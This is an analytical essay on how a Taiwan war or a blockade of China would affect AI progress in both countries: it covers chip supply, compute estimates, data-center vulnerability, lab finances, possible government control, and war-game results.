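The loss of outside ideas would take longer to matter. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT came out more than five years later. Most of the public research that will go into the models of 2028 already exists. Ending publication would therefore have almost no effect on frontier development in a war of a few months.

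The best evidence about a longer break comes from the First World War, which cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, and from the postwar boycott of German and Austrian scientists. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that scientists who had relied on the best foreign research then published less in leading journals and produced less Nobel-nominated work. AI researchers work much faster than chemists did in 1914, so they would probably feel such a break sooner.

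## Whether Chinese AI could keep advancing under blockade

Chinese AI would probably keep advancing under an American blockade, but much more slowly than in peacetime. China already makes AI processors without Taiwan's help, but it can't yet make enough of the memory they need. About two-fifths of its computing power is either in foreign data centers or was smuggled in.

In a blockade of China, the United States and its allies would stop ships and aircraft bound for the country, and their companies would stop selling it computing time, parts and repairs. The companies could end these sales within hours, without waiting for naval forces to deploy.

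### China's chips and models in late 2026

China has received about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, but estimates of its stock vary with what they count. Epoch AI's figures come to about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached 2.8 million by adding up the work that Chinese AI systems do. A colleague had just reached 2.7 million by counting chips, including some rented abroad. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2.8 million figure depends on a guess about how many chips are in use. The workloads needed only about 560,000 H100-equivalents, and the paper scaled this up by assuming that a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment. Assuming 15% instead would raise the total to about 3.7 million.

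The highest estimate, 4.6 million H100-equivalents, comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It includes about a million that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, which leaves roughly 3.6 million inside China. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the institute attributes another fifth of the total to smuggling, so perhaps 900,000 of those inside China were smuggled.

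Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Indictments and press investigations about chips that vanished on the way to other countries suggest 530,000, while multiplying the number of black-market dealers in China by their apparent sales suggests 700,000. The combined estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because investigators may have detected anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths of the trade. In one case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

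Data centers that use Chinese chips are still small by American standards. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*, 2026), around 7% of the roughly 1.1 million at xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*, 2026). Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, by which time Colossus 2 should be well past 1.8 million.

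Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the gap in computing power would suggest. *China's AI runs on American chips* (80,000 Hours) puts the best of them about six and a half months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports Institute for Progress calculations that a 16-fold lead in training compute should put American models about 13 months ahead, and that distillation recovers about half of that for China. The gap may already be widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that it could grow from between three and six months to about nine, as Washington closes off rentals of computing power and American labs make their models harder to copy.

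### What a blockade would take away

China would lose rented computing power first, because a cloud company can close an account in minutes. The United States has begun cutting off access in peacetime, with new rules in 2026 against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Tencent's president has told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models will slow, and Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases. Data centers elsewhere in Asia now have idle chips. Before the new rules, the Institute for Progress expected China's rentals to grow from one million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, accounting for over 40% of the growth in the country's computing power.

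Smuggling would also shrink, mostly because smugglers would have few chips to sell. Epoch AI estimates that they brought about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. After the loss of Taiwan's chip production, they would bid for scarce accelerators against American labs willing to pay several times the old price.

The shortage of memory would last longer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The uncertainty in both companies' figures would raise Huawei's share to 6% at most. Ascend chips use several kinds of memory:

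| Ascend chips in 2026 | Memory | Under a blockade in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 750,000 of the 950PR | Ordinary low-power memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | Production could continue |
| 430,000 of the 910C | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and smuggled HBM | The stockpile would be gone |
| 240,000 of the 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC | Production could continue |
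| 80,000 of the 950DT | Smuggled HBM | Production would mostly stop |

Chips with foreign memory provide over two-fifths of the computing power in the table. Epoch AI expects Chinese companies to use up their HBM stockpile, which once exceeded ten million stacks, in 2026. If a war had begun in 2025, they would still have had a large stockpile. The 950PR is a poor substitute for chips with foreign memory because its own memory is slow. It is suited to processing prompts but much less useful for generating responses.

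Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, would lose ASML's engineers and parts, as well as Japanese coating machines and photoresist. China has no proven replacement for ASML's machines. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced a candidate in 2023, but no fab has put it to use, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

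Oil matters much less to AI because China generates almost no electricity from it. China imports about 70% of its oil, though Russia and Kazakhstan can send some by pipeline. Before the Iran war, outside estimates put its reserves at roughly four months of imports, and it may have used some since. An oil shortage would hurt the army, truckers and chemical plants long before it cut power to data centers.

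### How long the fabs could run without foreign help

The evidence on how Chinese fabs would fare under blockade comes from partial cutoffs, because no export control has cut one off from all its foreign suppliers at once. In October 2018 the United States blocked American sales to Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company that was starting up a memory fab. American engineers left within days, and by early 2019 the Financial Times had reported that the fab would stop production for lack of materials.

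Yangtze Memory, China's largest maker of storage chips, already had its lines running when American toolmakers withdrew their staff in October 2022. The company delayed its expansion and cut jobs, but it kept producing, bought more Chinese machines, and within about a year was selling one of the most advanced storage chips on the market. The chipmaker SMIC lost access to the best American tools in 2020, but in 2023 a Huawei phone was found to contain its 7-nanometer processors.

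Japanese and European suppliers kept serving both companies, and a blockade would end that. According to Heffernan, ASML still sells its less advanced machines in China and expects the country to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales, including service. SMIC has therefore probably never had to run its most important machines without suppliers' help.

Photoresist would probably run short first, since it spoils within a year and Chinese companies make very little of the kind that advanced processes need. The lasers in ASML's older machines, the only kind SMIC has, also contain parts that wear out after a year or two of heavy use. SMIC uses up both quickly because it has no extreme ultraviolet machines and must expose some layers several times, which takes more resist and machine time, and because it discards many of its chips. The Center for a New American Security put SMIC's 7-nanometer yield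 at about 26% in September 2026, against 90% at TSMC, according to Heffernan. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that Huawei was getting close to 40% on its AI processors. Yields depend on chip size, so the 26% and 40% figures may not be comparable, but at 26% SMIC needs about three and a half times as many wafers as TSMC to make the same number of good chips.

However, AI accelerators need few wafers. Each Ascend 950 has two processors of about 400 square millimeters. At a 26% yield, one 300 mm wafer would supply about 20 accelerators, so making 1.5 million a year would take roughly 6,500 wafers a month. SMIC's total capacity is equivalent to around 450,000 300 mm wafers a month, most of them for older and simpler chips. If the Chinese government prioritized AI, it could reserve the country's best photoresist for Huawei and strip spare parts from other fabs, which have bought more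 than a thousand ASML machines.

An ordinary advanced fab would probably run at close to full output for six months to a year, after which output would fall as photoresist and spare parts ran out. Huawei's lines might last two or three years if they had priority for supplies over every other Chinese chipmaker. Fires, contamination and botched repairs could stop them much sooner, because fewer people would know how to fix the machines. The blockade would more certainly damage plans for new fabs, which need hundreds of new machines.

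### What China would still have

China would still have the chips already inside the country during a blockade. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. Many of Nvidia's H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong, which would be on China's side of any blockade.

China could have stockpiled far more AI chips against a blockade. Washington began considering licenses for the H200 in January 2026, but Chinese officials in effect blocked imports to push companies toward domestic chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would exceed everything China could make until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. They would also nearly double the stock now in the country.

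New HBM production would depend on CXMT. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of the company's HBM3 output is usable, though South Korean companies began shipping that generation in 2022. Epoch AI, drawing on the research firm SemiAnalysis, still expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Some of the machines for that expansion come from American companies and are already under export controls, but others are not. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for joining chips together, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

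Suppose the blockade began in January 2027 and CXMT could run its HBM lines but not add to them. At 30,000 wafers a month, it would make more than three times as much HBM as went into the 2026 chips. Those chips used only wafers started by about July 2026, because a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator. The HBM would be enough for a little over 500,000 H100-equivalents a year from Huawei and other Chinese designers. Accelerators with ordinary memory would add nearly 400,000, bringing Chinese output to about a million H100-equivalents a year, slightly more than Huawei's in 2026.

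Electricity wouldn't limit Chinese AI under a blockade. Horinger uses about 2,100 watts for each H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about 850, so a year's output of Chinese chips would need roughly two gigawatts. China gets most of its power from its own coal, dams, wind and sunlight, and Heffernan reports that it added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Under a blockade, China would have spare power but too few chips to use it, so Heffernan's conclusion that energy will decide the AI contest seems wrong for that case. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* draws the same conclusion from the Horinger figures. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues more generally that people mistake China's resources for useful capabilities.

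Chinese companies could get more from the chips they have. If only a fifth of those chips are working at any moment, as ChinaTalk guesses, raising that to two-fifths would add as much computing power as 3.6 million more chips, or over three years of wartime production. Some idle time is unavoidable, and owners who had hoarded chips would resist sharing them, but a wartime government could require them to.

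Chinese labs would have some trouble switching from Nvidia's software to Huawei's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't finish a run even with Huawei's engineers helping, and went back to Nvidia's. It is now moving its software to Huawei's system. American-designed chips provide most of China's computing power, so labs could at first keep training on Nvidia chips and use Ascends to serve customers. Most of their engineers would stay, since a war would close off jobs abroad.

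### Both countries' chips after one and three years

If Taiwan is cut off in January 2027, when the world has roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, and 72% of them are in the United States, the American stock would be 36 million, ten times what China has at home. If the United States also gets 72% of new chips, its stock would reach about 43 million after one year and 75 million after three, on the middle estimate of surviving supply. The table compares this with three possibilities for China. The peacetime row assumes that American compute grows 2.5-fold a year. It also assumes that China's compute, including rentals, grows from 4.6 million to 8.8 million in the first year, as the Institute for Progress expected, and keeps growing at that rate.

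| Case | China after one year | Ratio | China after three years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 8.8 million | 10 to 1 | 32 million | 17 to 1 |
| Chinese fabs run down: 0.5 million chips in the first year, then none | 4.1 million | 11 to 1 | 4.1 million | 18 to 1 |
| Output stays at 1 million a year | 4.6 million | 9 to 1 | 6.6 million | 11 to 1 |
| Expansion continues: 1, 2 and 4 million | 4.6 million | 9 to 1 | 10.6 million | 7 to 1 |

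The third row is the most likely for the first year. In that row, China's total after one year equals its prewar total, including the rented chips it lost. Nobody can be confident about the third year.

American chip supply is uncertain too. Under the pessimistic estimate of surviving supply, the United States would have only about 51 million H100-equivalents after three years, and its lead would shrink to about five to one if Chinese expansion also continued. Under the optimistic estimate, with Chinese fabs failing, the lead would be about 30 to one. Chip failures wouldn't change these ratios much, since both countries would lose about the same share of their stock. The ratios probably understate the American lead, because Ascend chips deliver less of their rated speed in practice than Nvidia's do.

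The peacetime row depends heavily on American growth. If the world's chip output doubled only every eighteen months, the American lead after three peaceful years would be about eight to one, roughly the same as it would be with a war.

### Who would lose more

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that losing Taiwan would hurt the West's AI much more than China's. This is plainly true of the number of chips lost. The United States would add about 7 million H100-equivalents in the first year instead of 54 million, a loss more than ten times China's whole stock. The difference is smaller as a share of the computing power each country would have had in peacetime. After one year, both would have about half. After three years, the United States would have 13% and China, if its output held steady, about 20%.

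China has less to lose from a war if US export controls already deny it the many chips it would otherwise rent. After three years, its chips at home would be at about 40% of their peacetime level, compared with 20% for its total including rented chips. Every peacetime measure that isolates Chinese AI makes it less vulnerable to a blockade, but also leaves it weaker when the blockade begins.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* takes a different view because it focuses on the American lead in compute rather than the loss of compute. It suggests that the United States might keep a good part of that lead, depending on how fast American and Chinese production grow. The post also considers a case where each country disables the other's fabs. The remaining American advantage would then be its larger stock of compute, which would be a big advantage at a ratio of ten to one.

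There is also an argument that invading Taiwan would set China back in AI. In peacetime, the argument goes, China can buy Taiwanese chips like everyone else. A war would probably destroy the foundries, or at least cut them off from foreign chemicals and machines. China is too far behind to replace them, whereas the United States and its allies already make most of the equipment and could rebuild. But since the October 2022 controls, TSMC can no longer make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers, and rebuilding would take years. The argument still holds for smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, which also come from Taiwan. It is also stronger after the first few years, when American plants would be making chips that SMIC couldn't match. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly the 5-nanometer level until at least the end of the decade.

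China's economy as a whole may be more vulnerable than that of the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate, based on tables of what industries buy from one another, that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Chinese factories put foreign chips into phones, cars and appliances, so a cutoff would idle workers as well as data centers. This doesn't contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, who were writing about AI, but the wider economic damage would leave Beijing with less money and political patience for AI research.

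The gap between American and Chinese models is usually measured in months, which would become misleading during a war. Suppose Chinese models were six and a half months behind on the day of the cutoff and neither country improved its models for a year. Chinese models would then match what American labs had eighteen and a half months earlier, although the difference in ability hadn't changed. If American progress slowed while Chinese labs kept learning from models they had already copied, the gap in months could grow even as the gap in ability shrank. An American official who looked only at the gap in months might then conclude that the blockade was working.

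## Whether the leading laboratories would survive a war

A lab could stop existing in its present form if an attack destroyed the data centers it uses, hackers stole or wrecked its systems, it ran out of money, or the government took control of it. In a war with China, an American lab would be more likely to lose its independence through money trouble or government control than to lose its buildings to missiles. Either way, its research could probably continue after an interruption.

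### Where the data centers are

Most of the largest AI data centers are well inland. Epoch AI tracks 96 large sites, using satellite images and building permits. Fourteen are in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. These five had the most computing power in late November 2026:

| Data center | Place | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | xAI | 1.11 million |
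| Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 0.82 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Near Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 0.77 million |
| Pryor | Pryor, Oklahoma | Google | 0.64 million |

The five together have about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, or 12% of the 36 million that the United States would have in January 2027. Losing all five would undo less than two months of peacetime growth in US compute.

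A single lab could suffer much more. If Anthropic's compute grew as fast as the industry's in 2026, it now uses about three million H100-equivalents, and New Carlisle provides over a quarter of them. If New Carlisle were destroyed in peacetime, Anthropic would replace that compute in about four months. If Taiwan were also lost and the American stock of compute grew by about 20% a year, it would take more than a year and a half.

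The computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should draw about 2,263 megawatts by 2028, roughly twice as much as any site today, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

Few of the largest sites are abroad. One of them, DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, draws 473 megawatts and is only about 2,000 km from southern China. But DayOne began as the foreign arm of a Chinese data center company, so Beijing might have reasons to leave it alone.

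### Missiles against the American mainland

The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's armed forces lists a conventionally armed version of the DF-27, a missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km, as in service. Erickson (2025), in *The Pentagon's New China Report*, calls this one of the Pentagon report's most significant revelations. The missile could reach Hawaii, Alaska and the northwest of the continental United States, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report*. Washington state and Oregon have large cloud data centers, but all five sites in the table are beyond the missile's range, more than 9,000 km from the nearest Chinese territory.

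China has other ways to hit the laboratories. Kim and Colby (2023), in *No Sanctuary*, a study for a Pentagon agency, divide these into weapons that China could use once and those it could use repeatedly. China could use cruise missiles hidden in shipping containers on merchant ships only once, because American forces would sink the ships soon after they fired. It could launch long-range missiles from its own territory repeatedly, but they are expensive and it would have few to spare. China's nuclear missiles can reach the whole United States, and Chinese military writers have discussed arming such missiles with conventional explosives. Congress canceled a similar American plan because an enemy couldn't tell nuclear and conventional missiles apart in flight.

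Kim and Colby expect China to choose targets whose loss would paralyze American forces, such as bomber bases, ports, command centers and the stations where undersea cables come ashore. The data centers they mention are the Pentagon's own, which number about 3,000, and they think China might target a few important ones, for example in Hawaii. Their study predates the giant AI sites, so it is weak evidence that China would ignore them.

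Commercial sites could become more tempting targets as the armed forces come to depend on them. The American military already runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The sites could also become more tempting if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would decide the war. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival might be more willing to strike AI infrastructure if it could do so without nuclear weapons, because it would expect milder retaliation.

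A long war would also increase the danger to the laboratories. The Taipei Times describes a study of nine possible wars. In one, neither side can win by conventional means, so each fires missiles at the other's civilian infrastructure and cultural monuments to force concessions. A famous data center would be a plausible target in that scenario.

### What Iranian drones did to Amazon

The best evidence of how commercial data centers fare in a war comes from the Persian Gulf. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Amazon confirmed all three incidents, and Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Uptime Institute,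 which certifies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company.

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out the fires did more damage. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains that Amazon divides each region into at least three separate zones, all within 100 km of one another, so that customers can switch zones if one fails. In the UAE, the attack knocked out two of the three zones at once. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, but these don't protect against drones.

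More than six months after Iranian strikes on its facilities in the UAE and Bahrain, Amazon had restored only five services in each country, with more than 130 still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. In September it told customers that it couldn't recover data they had kept only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Its next update on Bahrain isn't due until early 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

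Cheap weapons can therefore put a data center out of use for most of a year. Amazon's customers could move to its other sites, but if a lab lost a major site after a chip cutoff, nearly every other accelerator would already be in use. AI campuses are also much larger than the buildings in the Gulf and cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt. A replacement would take years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that reaching a gigawatt takes one to 3.6 years from the start of construction, even with new chips available.

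Distance would protect American sites from most of what happened in the Gulf, where the UAE faced more than 2,800 drones and missiles from nearby Iran. It wouldn't protect them from saboteurs inside the country. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases, some more than 4,000 km from Ukraine, with small drones it had hidden in trucks.

Work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has mostly continued since the attacks, but with much higher insurance costs. The UAE is considering spreading a planned five-gigawatt campus across the country. Oracle is still opening sites in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but an executive told The National that the company would rather not say where they all are (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). OpenAI, which was supposed to be the Emirati campus's first tenant, still hadn't signed a lease in September.

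### Hackers in the grid and in the labs

Erickson quotes the Pentagon's judgment that Chinese hacking campaigns such as Volt Typhoon have "burrowed into US critical infrastructure" in ways that could disrupt American operations in a crisis, especially one over Taiwan. In 2024 American cyber agencies reported that Volt Typhoon had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. Its targets included energy, water, transport and communications companies.

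China's access to critical infrastructure networks doesn't prove that it intends to attack them. CSIS's *Cyberattack on Civilian Critical Infrastructures in a Taiwan Scenario* judges that China has probably considered such attacks, on the assumption that a country doesn't scout targets it has no thought of attacking. RAND's *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (2024) describes a hypothetical campaign meant to slow military deployment and impose hardship on civilians, with failures spreading from one system to another. However, Renew Democracy Initiative's *The Home Threat of a War in Taiwan* notes that Russia did little to attack American infrastructure during the first two years of the war in Ukraine. Russia wasn't fighting the United States directly, though, which gave it a reason to hold back that China wouldn't have.

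A power cut of a few days would set a lab back a few days. A break-in at the lab could do more harm. The New York Times reported that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied discussions of its technology, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models. Another 2024 RAND study sorted defenses for model weights into five levels. Only the highest would stop the most determined operations by the strongest states, and the researchers thought no company could reach it soon without help from the national security agencies.

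Theft would give a Chinese lab a model it couldn't have trained, but the American lab would still have its own copy. Destruction is a limited danger because a model with two trillion parameters fits on one large hard drive, so a lab can keep copies in several places. Each copy is one more thing to steal, though. The worst case is probably a hidden intruder who corrupts experiments or training runs. Researchers might spend months on false results, and once they found out, the lab would have to stop and check everything. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training for weeks in 2026 over much smaller problems.

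### Labs with rich owners and labs without

Google and Meta could use their advertising income to keep their labs running through a market crash. Their founders also hold most of the shareholder votes, so investors couldn't force the companies to cut research, though the founders could still choose to cut it to save money.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to fall back on, though the money from Anthropic's stock market listing would help it survive a long closure of the markets. They also share investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), so its troubles could affect all three. If OpenAI or Anthropic ran out of cash, the most likely rescuer would be a cloud company that already owned part of it, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, or Google or Amazon for Anthropic, and the lab would become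 a department of that company.

Chinese labs divide in a similar way. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for research from their own sales, while Moonshot depends on investors, and DeepSeek began with money from a hedge fund that trades Chinese shares. Bankruptcy is a smaller risk for all of them, since Beijing could tell a state bank to lend, but they have less protection from the state. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin.

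Chinese data centers would also be closer to the fighting. Kim and Colby think the United States could hardly win without striking some military targets on the Chinese mainland. Huawei's site at Horinger is about 500 km from the coast, well within range of cruise missiles launched from American ships or aircraft. But an American president would have the same reasons as Chinese leaders to avoid civilian targets, at least at first.

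### How far the American government might go

The mildest form of state control is a contract, under which the lab remains private, chooses its own methods and sells the results to the government. The argument for contracts is that they are fast, because nobody has to reorganize anything, and that private investors keep paying for much of the work. American companies built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, mostly under contract. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's "Manhattan Project-like" recommendation largely followed this model, proposing multiyear contracts and top priority for supplies. But separate contracts leave chips and discoveries divided among rivals, and a lab can refuse terms it dislikes, as Anthropic did, though the Defense Production Act would limit that freedom in a war.

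A consortium goes further, with the government setting one goal and the labs pooling their computing power and staff to reach it. Aschenbrenner expects something like this, perhaps a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the state. The Manhattan Project is the usual precedent. The government owned the plants, but DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for a fee of one dollar above its costs, and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The companies kept their own businesses and went back to them after the war.

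AI labs would find it harder to join a consortium than DuPont found it to join the Manhattan Project, because DuPont had no bomb business to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to show their main commercial secrets to their main competitors. The labs might accept that if they were short of chips and the war was going badly, because pooling their chips would give them several times the computing power of any one lab.

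Nationalization would put the government in charge of the lab. President Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917, when freight trains had jammed the eastern ports and the companies couldn't agree on how to clear them. Officials pooled freight cars and terminals, canceled duplicate passenger trains and raised wages, partly to stop workers from leaving for munitions plants. They guaranteed the owners their average income from the three previous years and left most managers in place. The government returned the railroads to their owners in March 1920, after losing more than $1 billion.

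The parallel with AI would be a chip shortage in which rival labs were wasting chips on the same experiments. Security is another argument for nationalization, because officials could impose one standard on every lab. The main argument against nationalization comes from Katzke and Futerman, who think whoever controlled a successful state project to build superintelligence would have so much power at home that democratic checks probably wouldn't survive.

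Legal limits and cost would also push a president toward milder measures. Wilson acted under an act of Congress, but Truman seized the steel mills without one in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them within two months. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Before Anthropic's listing, its investors expected it to be worth $1.5–1.75 trillion, more than the whole defense request for 2027. Share prices would fall in a war, but temporary control would still cost far less than a purchase.

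A lab running out of money could come under state control without being seized. In 2009 the US government took about 60% of General Motors in return for rescuing it from bankruptcy, and sold its last shares in 2013. This seems more likely for OpenAI than a takeover on the railroad model. Google would be harder to bring under state control either way, because it doesn't need a rescue and its AI lab shares chips, staff and software with its search and cloud businesses.

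Beijing wouldn't have to choose formally among these arrangements. A state-backed fund has held 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with a seat on its board, since 2021. In a war, the government could order companies to share chips and researchers without changing the companies' ownership.

### People, models and chips

Frontier research depends on experienced people, working code, trained models and chips, all of which can survive the company that held them. Chips are the easiest to transfer. For example, xAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. A lab that lost every copy of a model's weights could retrain the model in perhaps three or four months if it still had the code, the data and enough chips.

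Teams can move as well. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board reinstated him within five days, so nobody learned how much the move would have set back their work. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller lab, and it released the new team's first large model about 17 months later. Microsoft was in no hurry because it could use OpenAI's models in the meantime, and a team that brought its code and weights along would restart much faster. A takeover that kept the staff together might delay their work by a few months, while one that scattered them could delay it by a year or more.

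Researchers would therefore be the most serious loss, and an enemy could realize this. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* lists assassinations among the likely results if leaders decided during a war that AI would be decisive. Israel killed at least ten Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. A government that believed its AI program depended on a few hundred people would probably move them to guarded sites, as the United States did with its physicists at Los Alamos, and some would refuse to go.

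## Blockade, limited war and long war compared

The delay to AI would depend mostly on how long Taiwan's chips stayed off the market, which could be much longer than the fighting. By rough calculation, frontier AI would be about eight months behind its peacetime path after a five-month blockade, a little over two years behind after a month-long invasion that left the fabs standing, and about three and a half years behind after a five-year war.

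### Invasion in the war games

The best-known public war games on Taiwan come from CSIS. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian 2023) describes 24 games in which China tries to land an army on the island in 2026. The designers based fixed combat rules on past landings such as Normandy and on weapons performance data, so that no umpire's opinion decided a battle. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games simulated three to four weeks, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*.

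In every game, the invasion began with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. Tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers then crossed the strait. In most games American submarines, bombers and fighters, often with Japanese help, crippled the fleet that supplied them, and Taiwan stayed self-governing. That result depended on Taiwan fighting on until help came and on Japan letting American aircraft fly combat missions from its bases.

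In the war games, the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships. In three weeks it suffered about half as many casualties as in twenty years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. China's navy was in ruins, and tens of thousands of its soldiers were prisoners. Taiwan had no electricity or basic services. The blackout matters more for AI than who won, because it would stop even undamaged chip fabs.

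CSIS left blockades and the use of nuclear weapons out of its war games. The Hill's *Think tank simulation predicts ‘heavy’ losses on all sides* adds that a real war might last longer than the three or four weeks covered by the games.

### Blockade in the war games

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) reports 26 more games, set in 2028, in which China tries to stop ships from reaching Taiwan. China had four possible levels of force, from coast guard boardings to missile attacks on American bases. Taiwan and the United States also had four, from Taiwan guarding only its own waters to American strikes on the Chinese mainland. In 21 games, the designers fixed both sides' levels and played 20 weeks. In the other five, teams of former officers, officials and scholars chose their own levels over three to five weeks.

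These four fixed games show how much the results varied:

| China | Taiwan and the United States | Main losses | Taiwan's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards and seizes ships | Taiwan guards its own waters, alone | 87% of merchant ships fail to get through | Below half of demand by week 9 |
| Uses submarines and mines | US forces fight at sea | China loses its submarine threat within a month | Back to normal from week 7 |
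| Attacks ships with all its forces | US forces fight at sea | 25 US warships; 206 US and 684 Chinese fighters | About 80% for 13 weeks, then normal |
| Also bombs Taiwan and US bases | US forces fight at sea | Two US carriers and 33 other US warships | Zero in week 5, never above 10% afterwards |

When each side used everything short of nuclear weapons, about 20,500 people died on the American side, which includes Taiwan and Japan, and 13,500 on the Chinese side.

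The five free games are better evidence of how a blockade might end. Two grew into general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. In others, the teams managed to limit the fighting, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). Nobody from China took part, and five games are too few to show how likely either ending is. At the launch, Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities doubted that many countries would join in, because rerouting ships doesn't threaten their survival. Without Japan's ports and air bases, each supply trip took twice as long, and American fighters had to fly from carriers.

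The games also suggest Taiwan's fabs could run longer than the island's small gas reserves imply. Gas ran out in about ten days, but coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20. Cancian assumes the government would give chipmakers priority for electricity. Under a total blockade, chipmaking continued until the coal ran out and electricity fell to 24% of its pre-blockade level in week 9.

During a blockade, an airlift too small to supply Taiwan could easily carry out its AI chips. If Taiwan ships ten million accelerators a year and each weighs two kilograms, the total is 20,000 tons, or 500 flights by a C-17 military transport carrying 40 tons each. Feeding and powering the island takes about 43,000 tons of cargo a day. Planes could also bring in high-bandwidth memory. A blockade enforced by coast guard boarding parties might therefore do little harm to AI labs, provided China hesitated to shoot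 down aircraft. At higher levels of force, China could stop the flights, and foreign engineers would probably have left already.

### RAND on a long war

CSIS has no game that lasts a year. The usual source on longer wars is RAND's *War with China* (2016), by David Gompert, Astrid Cevallos and Cristina Garafola. It considers conventional wars between 2015 and 2025, either mild or severe, and either brief or up to a year long.

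RAND estimated that a severe war lasting a year would cut American GDP by 5–10% and Chinese GDP by 25–35%. China would lose far more because the fighting would close the seas that carry much of its trade. Bloomberg later estimated a loss of 6.6% for the United States, which is within RAND's range, and 11% for China. Its figure for China is less than half of RAND's lowest, partly because Bloomberg assumed that China would keep its own chips for its factories.

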